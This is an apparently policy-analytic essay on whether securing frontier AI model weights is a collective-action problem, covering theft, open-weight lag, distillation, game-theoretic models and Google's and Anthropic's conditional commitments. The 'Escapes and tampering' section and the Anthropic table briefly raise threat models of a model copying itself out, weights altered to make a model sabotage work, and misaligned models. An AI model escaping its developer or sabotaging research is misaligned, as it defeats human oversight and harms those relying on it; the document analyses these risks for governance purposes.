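A criminal group may have the resources for only one serious operation. If one developer improves its security, the group can attack another that has a similar model and weak security. The improvement shuts the group out only if every other developer is already beyond its reach. Extra security may also achieve nothing because the attacker could never have stolen the model, which Google believes is true of most people who would want a model's help with biological weapons.

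Insiders are a more important exception. An employee who steals weights out of greed or anger usually has access at only one company, so stopping that person does not shift the theft to another company. An intelligence service recruiting an insider can still choose among companies. The exception matters for the acceleration threshold because security level 3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups.

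A thief avoids the cost of training the model but still needs computing power to run it, and more chips for experiments. Running a model that automates research may cost about as much as the research team it replaces, so a group that could never have afforded Google's researchers could not run many copies of one that only just meets the definition, although the cost would presumably fall later.

A shortage of chips can limit even a large state. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A Chinese laboratory with a stolen model that can automate research could still do a great deal of research, but it would probably work more slowly than an American company with the same model.

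Thieves need computing power to use stolen weights. This makes theft less harmful overall, but it helps the case for acting alone less than one might expect. The thieves with enough chips are mainly states and large companies, and states are also the attackers best able to try every developer or find the weakest. Google's argument therefore works best for the thieves who can use what they steal.

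### Escapes and tampering

Google wants the same security to stop a model from copying itself out. In this case no attacker is choosing between companies. A Gemini model has to get out of Google's own systems, so a rival's weak security doesn't change how hard it is to escape. It also doesn't make an escaped Gemini model less dangerous, unless a rival's model has already escaped and done as much harm as it could.

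Under the matching clause, Google could accept a model's security because a rival's security is no better, even if neither is strong enough to stop an escape.

Security also protects against what Google calls "unauthorized modification", in which an intruder changes the weights instead of copying them. The intruder might train the model to sabotage certain kinds of work. This would harm the people who rely on that model, including Google's own researchers if they use it to build its successors. Google's security helps protect them from this even if other developers' security is weak.

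Part of the benefit a developer gets from spending on security depends little on what its rivals do. If the only danger were theft by a state that could steal from another developer instead, upgrading from SL3 to SL4 might seem hardly worthwhile, but the danger of escape or tampering could still justify it. Google doesn't separate these benefits when it says that the value of security depends on others.

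### Open-weight models

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one in a dangerous capability, guarding the closed model's weights no longer keeps that capability from anyone. Weight security can therefore only delay access to the capability, and the length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months. The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the top open-weight model in October 2026, level with where closed models were six to seven months earlier.

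AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reached a similar estimate using AISI's own tests. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks that each test one hacking skill, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it did as well as a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

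CAISI's estimates are at the longer end. It found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI also put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the leading US models and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder points out that an independent index shows a fairly constant gap, and suspects CAISI of having a political agenda.

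Four to eight months is a reasonable summary, but none of these organisations measured the ability to automate AI research. AISI warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. The estimates also start from the day a closed model comes out, and a thief might steal it weeks or months before that. And if AI had already sped up AI research, a lag of the same length would mean a bigger difference in capability.

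Suppose the lag for research automation were six months. With five developers at 30%, the chance of at least one theft in that time would be 59%. If all five improved to 3%, it would fall to 7%. This large reduction would last only until somebody published an equivalent model.

Six months could still matter a lot. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get anything similar without safeguards. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 as an attacker could, turning security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A theft would end the preparation time early. Defenders can usually repair a browser in months, but it is much less clear what society could do in that time to prepare for automated AI research.

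Open-weight models also complicate Google's phrase "all relevant organizations". A developer that publishes its weights deliberately lets anyone copy them. If one company published a model that could automate AI research, anyone with enough chips could use that capability, even if every other company met SL4. An industry-wide standard would therefore have to cover when developers may publish weights, as well as how they must guard the weights they keep private.

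### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor can obtain some of a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The practice is common and often legitimate, as when a company makes a cheaper version of its own model.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three others allegedly extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies say this greatly shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs. China calls the claims "unfounded accusations",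 according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. The same article says Anthropic reported disrupting distillation attacks from seven Chinese laboratories since its first disclosure in February.

SL4 would not have prevented any of this, because the models' answers leave the company through the service it sells. Blocking accounts is only a partial remedy. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign buyers paying for logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

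Distillation has limits too. In November 2026, The Straits Times published *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Reuters writes that distillation can pass on selected skills to smaller models that cost less to run, but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's poor hacking results fit the allegation that Moonshot distilled it from Anthropic's models. Distillation might explain these results because a student model has little to copy where the teacher model refuses to answer, but this is a guess.

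A developer can also defend against distillation, though not theft, by keeping the model to itself. If Google used an automating model only for its own research, outsiders would have no answers to collect, but Google would give up all the revenue the model might have earned.

The best available evidence on whether copiers switch targets comes from the agencies' account. The agencies report that the companies spread their requests over several providers and routes, using software that switched routes automatically when one was blocked. This supports the premise that blocked attackers go elsewhere, though opening another account is far easier than breaking into another company's data centre. The agencies also say the companies tried to copy the best capabilities of each American model. This counts against the premise that models are near substitutes, because a company that considered them interchangeable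 would have needed to copy only one.

### Leaked research ideas

Rivals can also catch up by learning how the leading developer trains its models. Leaks of these techniques shorten the developer's lead, and its own weight security does the most good while it is ahead.

If algorithms are still improving at the estimated rate RAND cites, a rival eight months behind in technique would halve the computing power it needs by learning everything the leader knows. For a developer short of chips, that is as useful as doubling its supply.

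A rival that learns a developer's techniques still has to train its own model to reach the same capability, which takes time and money that a thief of weights doesn't need. But leaks of techniques are harder to stop than theft of weights, because employees take what they know with them when they change jobs. If its techniques leaked early enough, a developer could keep its weights perfectly safe and gain only the few months a rival needs for a training run.

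### Which of Google's claims survives

The weaker claim, that one developer's security loses much of its social value, holds if the same attackers can get the same capability elsewhere and a single theft is enough to cause disaster. This claim justifies the common standards that Google DeepMind asked for in February 2025.

The wording "only if all relevant organizations" is much harder to defend. It is correct if an attacker can always find the weakest developer and that developer's model is as useful as any other. Otherwise partial protection does some good, and against insiders, escapes and tampering it may do nearly as much good as it would if other developers were well protected too. The wording also overstates what full compliance would achieve. Even if every company that keeps its weights secret reached SL4, the capability could still spread through published weights, distillation and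 leaked techniques.

How much rivals' poor security reduces the social value of a developer's own security depends mostly on how its models compare with others. If a company's model is no better than one anybody can download, securing it protects society little, whatever its rivals do. If several companies are equally advanced at the frontier, each one's security protects society less as the others' security gets worse. But until another developer catches up with the first company to reach the automation threshold, a thief has no comparable model to steal instead, so rivals' poor security is no reason for that company to settle for less than SL4.

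## When securing weights is a free-rider problem and when it is an assurance problem

A developer's security can benefit society less when its rivals' security is poor, but a company decides what to spend by comparing its own costs and benefits. It may prefer to leave the expense to its rivals even when it knows they will pay, or it may be willing to pay its share only if it is confident that they will pay theirs. Google DeepMind called weight security a collective-action problem without specifying which of these it meant. Good information can give a hesitant company the confidence to pay, but it does little to persuade one that wants its rivals to pay instead.

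### Public goods and free riders

Google calls the safety of frontier models a public good. Economists use that term for something that its supplier cannot keep from anyone and that does not run out as more people enjoy it. If Google secures Gemini, it cannot reserve the extra safety for its own customers.

Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that encourage it: what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member loses more by contributing than it gains, and one member's choice has little effect on the rest. Each member can then conclude that contributing is a loss whatever the others do, and the good may never exist. The problem can therefore arise without any actual free riders. If no company paid for SL4, no company could benefit from another's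 SL4 protection.

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) built a general theory of groups around the free-rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with explaining why the problem gets worse as a group grows, and with suggesting a way around it by giving contributors a private benefit. A union does this when it offers its members cheaper insurance.

Weight security benefits the company that invests in it, because guarding its weights also guards its trade secrets. There are also only a few frontier companies, and they watch one another closely, so one company's choice may well affect what the others do. Both facts make collective action easier here than in the large groups that interested Olson.

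In an assurance problem, each party would do its share if it were confident that the others would. The Encyclopedia uses "collective action problem" only for conflicts of interest, and "coordination problem" when the only obstacle is a lack of information. By that definition, Google DeepMind's term would cover free riding but not a pure assurance problem, though the company was probably not using it so strictly in a blog post.

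### Walls, chains and luggage

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) analysed weakest-link goods, where only the smallest contribution counts, as in a chain where each person is responsible for one link, and best-shot goods, where only the largest counts. He showed that people underprovide weakest-link goods less severely than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more severely.

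Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains why by working out how much effort each party would choose. When security depends on total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. When it depends on the weakest link, any effort beyond the other party's is wasted, and doing less makes both less secure. Each party therefore matches the other until more effort is no longer worthwhile. Any common level is stable, from zero up to the most that the least interested party would find worthwhile. Everyone would be best off at the top of that range, but companies that match each other at SL2 may have no reason to move up alone, even if they would all prefer to match at SL3.

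The weakest-link model fits state attackers that look for the easiest target, but not insiders or escaping models. It also implies that a developer should stop guarding its weights once someone publishes an equivalent model, even though the developer still has secrets it wants to keep.

A model that adds up contributions fits weight security even less, since extra guards at Google cannot make up for missing guards at another company. The best-shot model does fit one part of the work, the design of new defences. Once one group has worked out how to isolate an AI model without severely hampering the people who use it, other developers can copy the design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for such designs. Hirshleifer's result implies that design is the work companies are most likely to leave to others.

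*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) offers the closest analogy to weight theft, although it is mostly about airline luggage. Two airlines each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. A bomb can come from an airline's own bags or from a bag transferred from the other airline, which nobody screens again. In the paper's example, an airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of a bomb from its own bags and a 10% chance of passing one to its partner, and a bomb causes a loss of 1,000.

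Screening is worth up to 200 to an airline if its partner also screens, but only 180 if the partner does not, because the airline may then lose a plane anyway. At a price of 185, each airline screens only if the other does. Both would be better off screening, since each would pay 185 instead of facing an expected loss of 280. Kunreuther and Heal call this a coordination problem. At prices between 200 and 280, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by not screening whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both screened.

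A careful AI developer, like the careful airline, still suffers if a careless rival loses an equivalent model. But thieves choose their targets, whereas the bombs in Kunreuther and Heal's basic model arrive with fixed probabilities. Kunreuther and Heal also discuss burglars, who choose their targets too. A householder who advertises an alarm diverts burglars to the neighbours, who then have more reason to buy alarms. A hidden device such as LoJack, a car tracker that thieves cannot see, protects everybody a little, and they cite a finding that its buyers get less than 10% of the total social benefit. A developer that advertises its security therefore puts more pressure on its rivals to improve theirs than one that keeps its defences secret.

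### A game with two developers

A small game with invented numbers shows the difference between the two cases. Two developers have equally capable models, and each decides whether to secure its weights at a cost of c. A developer that does so gets a private benefit of 1 because its own secrets stay safe. Securing weights also lowers the risk of disaster, which is worth 1 to each developer if only one secures its weights and 5 to each if both do.

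| | B secures | B does not secure |
|---|---|---|
| **A secures** | A: 6 − c, B: 6 − c | A: 2 − c, B: 1 |
| **A does not secure** | A: 1, B: 2 − c | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B does not secure, A gets 2 − c by securing and 0 otherwise, so A secures if c is below 2. If B does secure, A gets 6 − c by securing and 1 otherwise, so A secures if c is below 5. Both are better off securing together than not at all if c is below 6. This gives four cases:

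- **c below 2:** each developer secures whatever the other does.
- **c between 2 and 5:** each secures only if the other does. This is the assurance problem.
- **c between 5 and 6:** each prefers not to secure whatever the other does, although both would gain if both secured. This is the free-rider problem.
- **c above 6:** the developers do not gain even if they act together.

Google warned in its February 2025 Framework that its own adoption might depend on what others did. A developer in the assurance case would write this. But a developer with costs between 5 and 6, which would not secure its weights even if everyone else did, could use the same words as an excuse, so we cannot tell from the warning alone which case Google is in.

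The boundaries depend on how much more the second developer's security adds than the first's, which depends on how thieves behave. The table keeps the private benefit at 1 and the shared gain from joint security at 5.

| Thieves' behaviour | Shared gain if only one secures | Secures regardless | Secures only if the other does | Free-rider problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1 | c below 2 | 2 to 5 | 5 to 6 |
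| Thieves always find the weaker developer | 0 | c below 1 | 1 to 6 | Never |
| Every theft adds the same harm | 2.5 | c below 3.5 | Never | 3.5 to 6 |

A developer can't free ride when thieves always find the weaker developer, because one that skips its share of security gets none of the shared benefit. If every theft adds the same harm, a developer's choice about whether to secure its weights doesn't depend on what the other does, so there is no assurance problem.

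Assurance problems may be less common than the original game suggests. Take the five-company theft odds used earlier, with independent attempts on every company and a disaster that would cost each company 100. Leaving out private benefits, a company would pay up to 6.5 for security if none of the others had paid and up to 24 if all four had, but all five would gain from paying up to 69 each. The free-rider range, from 24 to 69, is therefore more than twice as wide as the assurance range, from 6.5 to 24. This illustrates Olson's point about group size, because each company pays the full cost of its own security but shares the benefit with four others.

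### What high security costs

Public information about the real value of c is mostly qualitative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that closing the gaps in weight security will take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, though developers could make some improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated.

Slower research is probably the larger burden. SL3 restricts staff access and SL4 isolates storage, so researchers who want to examine a model's inner workings may have to wait for access or do without it, especially under SL4. The LessWrong post *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security strong enough to stop states would slow both safety and capabilities research a lot, and that many people in the field underestimate this. If so, SL4 would also burden the public by delaying safety research.

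In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage considers a security measure that slows a company's research or product development by a hypothetical 50%. Much smaller slowdowns would also hurt. A company that works 10% more slowly loses about five weeks a year, which is more than half of the nine-week period in which the four leading companies released their models in spring 2026.

Better engineering could reduce this cost. Thiergart and colleagues want security standards for AI data centres to be "productivity-optimised", and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also aims to combine the highest security with productivity and national competitiveness. In the original game, a design that lowers c from 5.5 to 4.5 turns a free-rider problem into an assurance problem, even though the companies' motives don't change.

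### What a developer gains for itself

*CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a chip's memory, describes a severe private loss from theft. For many providers the trained model is the whole product, and a competitor with a stolen copy could offer it at negligible extra cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. Both papers argue for new security technology, and they describe something close to the worst case. No leading company seems to be years ahead of the others, and a thief still has to pay for the computing power to serve customers.

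*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing their spending on training and instead get better answers by letting models compute for longer. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training, and running the model at scale could cost far more. Securing the weights would therefore bring less benefit to both the developer and everyone else. This depends on training costs levelling off, which may not happen.

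The developer's loss also depends on who steals the model. A foreign company selling it could take customers away, while an intelligence service using it quietly might not reduce the developer's revenue. Customers might also lose trust in a company that failed to protect its most valuable files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Either thefts are rare or victims do not notice or report them, and in both cases it is hard for a security team to show its board what a theft would cost.

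### Where SL2, SL3 and SL4 probably fall

SL2 is probably worthwhile for any frontier developer, whatever its rivals do. The same measures protect customers' data, and developers don't seem to need an agreement to adopt them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. He stressed that companies do not state this publicly.

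Some companies would probably adopt SL3 out of self-interest, while others would do so only if assured that their competitors would too. Some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminal groups and insiders, according to the International AI Safety Report, while others have made no public security commitment. The first group may have lower costs or more to lose. *CloakLM* points out that companies often run finished models on rented chips in shared data centres, which are harder to control than a purpose-built training cluster. A company that owns its data centres should find SL3 cheaper.

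Unequal costs can lead both parties to secure their weights. If A's cost is 1.5 and B's is 4, A secures regardless and B then follows, since 4 is below 5. But if B's cost were 5.5, B would free ride on A. With more than two parties, a small group's investment can make it worthwhile for everyone else to invest. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, study the smallest such group and show that it is also the cheapest. Varian adds that a weakest-link system gets less reliable as more parties with different costs join, because the party with the highest cost determines its reliability.

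Free riding is most likely at SL4, because RAND expects that level to require sacrifices in productivity. For today's models, those sacrifices may even outweigh what all developers together would gain.

At the automation threshold, the private benefit of securing the model rises because the model is worth much more to its owner. The cost also rises, because research moves faster and each week of delay loses more progress. It is unclear which effect is larger. If one developer reaches the threshold first and its rival has nothing comparable to steal, the leader's security alone produces the whole shared gain of 5. The leader then secures its model at any cost below 6 and has no reason to wait for its rival.

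### Information and enforcement

In the assurance case, if A thinks B will secure its weights with probability p, A gains by securing its own when p is greater than (c − 2)/3, where c is the cost of securing. At a cost of 3, A needs to think the chance is better than one in three. At 4.4, A needs to be more than 80% sure. More expensive measures therefore require stronger evidence that rivals will adopt them, even when every company sincerely wants all of them to do so.

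A promise may not be enough, because a company can exaggerate its security and outsiders can rarely check. Private knowledge of costs adds to the problem. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyse a weakest-link good where each party knows only its own cost of contributing. They find several possible outcomes, all of them inefficient.

Visible action works better. If A moves first and B can see what A has done, A should secure at any cost between 2 and 5, because B will follow and both will get 6 − c. Varian proves more generally that parties who take turns contributing to a weakest-link good reach the highest level that the least interested party will support. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) also had people contribute in turn and confirmed that free riding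 was lowest for weakest-link goods. A developer that believes it faces an assurance problem should therefore consider securing its weights first and proving that it has done so.

When c is between 5 and 6, A cannot get B to secure by going first. B sees that A has secured, chooses not to pay and gains 1, while A loses more than 3. Full information does not help, because doubt about A is not why B refuses to pay.

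A fine can change B's decision. At a cost of 5.5, a fine above 0.5 is enough to make each developer secure its weights if the other does. But unless the fine exceeds 3.5, it is also a stable outcome for neither to secure. A fine between 0.5 and 3.5 therefore turns the free-rider problem into an assurance problem, in which the developers still need to convince each other that they will secure. Whoever imposes the fine also needs evidence of who has secured.

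### What models of AI races add

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), without a formal model, that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety and security, and that companies might have to solve collective-action problems to prevent this. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a formal model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built in 2016. In it, each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety lowers its chance of winning the race, and the winner's level determines the chance of avoiding a disaster that hits everyone equally. Each competitor has a reason to cut safety to get ahead, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

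Competition for first place can also produce free riding in the two-developer game. Suppose securing costs 3 in money and effort, and a developer that secures alone loses another 3 to its rival, which pulls ahead. If both secure, neither loses ground and each ends up with 3. But a developer that skips security while its rival secures gets 4, with 1 from the lower risk and 3 from the ground it gains. Without that competitive gain, it would get only 1, less than the 3 from securing, and the game would be an assurance problem.

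Securing weights differs from the safety measures in these race models because it protects a company's lead. Both take time, but extra safety tests give a company no advantage over its rivals. The same difference matters between countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between economies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each values its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses loses by that measure. Securing its models also slows a country down, but it keeps them from its opponent, so the country comes out ahead if the capability it denies its opponent, times that multiple, exceeds the capability it gives up.

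Theft can also weaken the incentive to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that rivals who steal weights can close a technological gap quickly and at minimal cost. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also discusses such losses, and its revised payoff table gives a country the same payoff, 3, whether it races alone or neither side races. Since a country gains nothing extra by racing alone, it lacks the incentive to defect that defines a prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in its war games, and that players often discovered too late that they had failed to protect their work.

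Better security might make racing more attractive because it preserves leads. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that laboratories would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly if they all published their capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. Gan's result concerns published research rather than stolen models, and he notes that real publications arrive late and also reach foreign rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a different danger, that a rival state may attack a national project that is too secure to spy on.

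Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a pattern much like the one in the two-developer game. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and going too far ahead of safety research risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. At low risk, both always race. At high risk, only restraint is stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their model doesn't include theft, but hidden security failures should similarly make cooperation on security harder to sustain.

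### Harm to people outside the industry

The analysis so far counts only developers' gains and losses. A disaster caused by a stolen model would mostly harm other people, and a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models the total damage from a breach as (1 + e) times the firm's own expected loss, where e measures the harm to outsiders. A firm that counts only its own loss acts as if e were zero.

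If joint security in the two-developer game is also worth 20 to everyone else, its total value is 32, with 6 going to each developer and 20 to the public. Society gains if securing the weights costs each developer less than 16, but the developers gain only if it costs each of them less than 6. At a cost of 8 each, both would agree to leave their weights poorly protected. Society would then lose 16 compared with joint security, even though neither developer was free riding or mistrusted the other.

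An industry agreement can therefore solve the companies' problem without addressing losses to the public. In Gan's race model, likewise, the pace that suits all laboratories best is calculated without counting losses to anyone else. Kunreuther and Heal note that the owner of a building that collapses does not pay for all the disruption that follows, which may justify a building code even if the owners have no conflict with one another.

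Developers may care about outsiders for their own sake, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if firms take social losses into account. In the example, if each developer counted a quarter of the public's benefit as its own, the two would agree to secure their weights at any cost up to 11 each, which is nearly twice their original limit but well short of 16.

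## Commitments that depend on what other developers do

A developer that will pay for security only if its rivals do can write that condition into its safety policy. Google's matching clause, for example, lets the company judge a model's security adequate because comparable models are no better protected. Anthropic and OpenAI have worded their conditions differently, and the differences affect how much security each company has committed to.

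Such policies combine three kinds of commitment. Under an unconditional promise, the company must provide a set level of protection whatever other developers do. Under a promise to match, it starts from a lower level and has to raise it when a rival does better. Under a permission to match, it starts from a higher level but may drop below it when rivals do worse.

Suppose a developer has a model that can automate AI research and considers SL4 the right security level for it. The table shows the protection the developer must provide under a simple version of each design.

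| Design | All rivals at SL2 | One rival at SL4, the others at SL2 | All rivals at SL4 | Rivals' security unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional promise of SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |
| Start at SL2, promise to match the best rival | SL2 | SL4 | SL4 | SL2 |
| Start at SL4, permission to match the weakest rival | SL2 | SL2 | SL4 | SL4 |

The last column matters most in practice, because companies reveal little about how they guard their weights. A developer that has promised to match other developers' security can stay at SL2 if it has no evidence that anyone does better, while one that is only allowed to match them must stay at SL4 until it has evidence that someone does worse.

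### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, initially made what looked like an unconditional promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces how an exception in a footnote to Anthropic's policy grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the policy's second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would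 then also press the US government to regulate. The commitment therefore allowed Anthropic to match less careful developers, although many people thought it was binding and, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them.

In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 standard, the set of safeguards it activated that month for models that might help people with modest resources make biological or chemical weapons. It no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from a model able to do a junior researcher's job was mostly sabotage inside the company rather than theft. RAND's SL3 does aim to stop insiders, so ASL-3 security is weaker in that respect.

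### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and divided the measures into two sets. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists measures that the company expects to take regardless of what its rivals do, and more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective-action problem.

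Google DeepMind had used the same term a year earlier for a different argument, that security does less good when a thief can steal a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic's concern is that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A company could accept either argument without the other. In the two-developer game, Google's argument means that a developer gains less by acting alone, and Anthropic's means that it loses more.

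Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons when it announced the rewrite. It had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would create a consensus about the danger, but its tests often could not show whether a model had reached one. Governments had moved slowly, and the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited RAND's judgment that SL5 is not yet possible as an example. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but Anthropic moved SL4 into its industry recommendations, which RAND did not call impossible.

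Anthropic has one threshold for automated AI research, which a developer can reach in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, where automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain.

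| Danger | Anthropic's own plan at this threshold | What it recommends that every frontier developer show |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Fund and complete "moonshot" research projects on security | Theft would not make a catastrophe significantly likelier, even if a top-tier state were the thief; this probably takes roughly SL4 |
| Insiders | Log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models | Even insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to do catastrophic harm |
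| Misaligned models | Test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining its inner workings | The models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |
| Misuse | Find ways around its own safeguards better than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes do | Even state-backed users could not do significantly more catastrophic harm |

The plans mostly specify work to do rather than results to achieve, as the recommendations do. Anthropic could complete its moonshot projects without finding a practical route to SL4 and still have kept its commitments. Its goals can still be demanding. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met its goal on finding ways around its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early.

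Anthropic recommends stricter security for the industry than Google does. It recommends SL4 for a doubling of AI progress, whereas Google recommends SL3 for its acceleration threshold. Anthropic also thinks roughly SL4 is likely to be necessary for models that could substitute for the few specialists who can design new biological or chemical weapons. Google recommends SL2+ for its weapons threshold, which concerns thieves with fewer resources.

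### Rivals who need not count as thieves

Anthropic adds an unusual qualification to the SL4 recommendation. It says a developer should defend against the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers bound by such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their model weights.

The idea makes sense if weight security is meant to prevent a catastrophe. If a thief is forced to keep the owner's safeguards, the theft harms the owner's business but adds much less to the public's risk. The necessary security level then depends on who remains outside the regime. SL3 could be enough if every state able to mount SL4-class operations had joined, because the strongest outsiders might then be criminal groups. If even one such state stayed out, everybody would still need SL4.

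A regime that grew in this way would make security less burdensome for its members, so a developer would have more reason to join as others did. Anthropic's rule lowers the security a developer needs when its rivals are trustworthy, whereas matching clauses lower it when rivals are careless.

Anthropic's qualification depends heavily on the word "credible". A state that steals a model from another member is already breaking the rules, or at least their spirit, so the owner cannot assume that it will follow the rules on safeguards afterwards. An agreement among companies wouldn't bind their governments' intelligence agencies. States can also leave the regime, and a developer that had settled for SL3 because a state belonged to it would then be exposed, since SL4 cannot be built quickly. A regime among developers also doesn't stop a model from copying itself out. The qualification is best read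 as describing what successful cooperation would make unnecessary, and no existing agreement comes close to justifying a lower level on these grounds.

### When competitors' conduct binds Anthropic

Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic accepts stronger duties. In the appendix, "highly capable" describes a model that crosses the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
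|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To delay as needed until its overall reduction of risk is at least as good as theirs |
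| One competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could copy at comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead applies when acting alone does the most good, because a thief could not steal a comparable model from anyone else. It also addresses Anthropic's worry about falling behind, since a company with a long lead can wait without losing it. But Anthropic doesn't say how long a "significant" lead is, and competitors don't announce what they are building, so clear evidence that nobody else is close will be rare.

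Suppose Anthropic and four competitors all have highly capable models. Anthropic and one competitor protect theirs at SL3, the other three are at SL4, and Anthropic isn't in the lead. If the competitor at SL3 cannot argue that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic has no duty to delay. If Anthropic could match SL4 at comparable cost, it must make a significant effort to do so, but it may keep developing in the meantime. Once the last competitor reaches SL4 and all four can argue that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic must stop until it has caught up. A single careless competitor can therefore suspend Anthropic's strongest duty. Even when that duty applies, Anthropic compares overall risk reduction, so it could make up for weaker weight security with better monitoring.

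Anthropic has promised least for the most likely situation, in which several companies are about level and at least one is careless. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision open.

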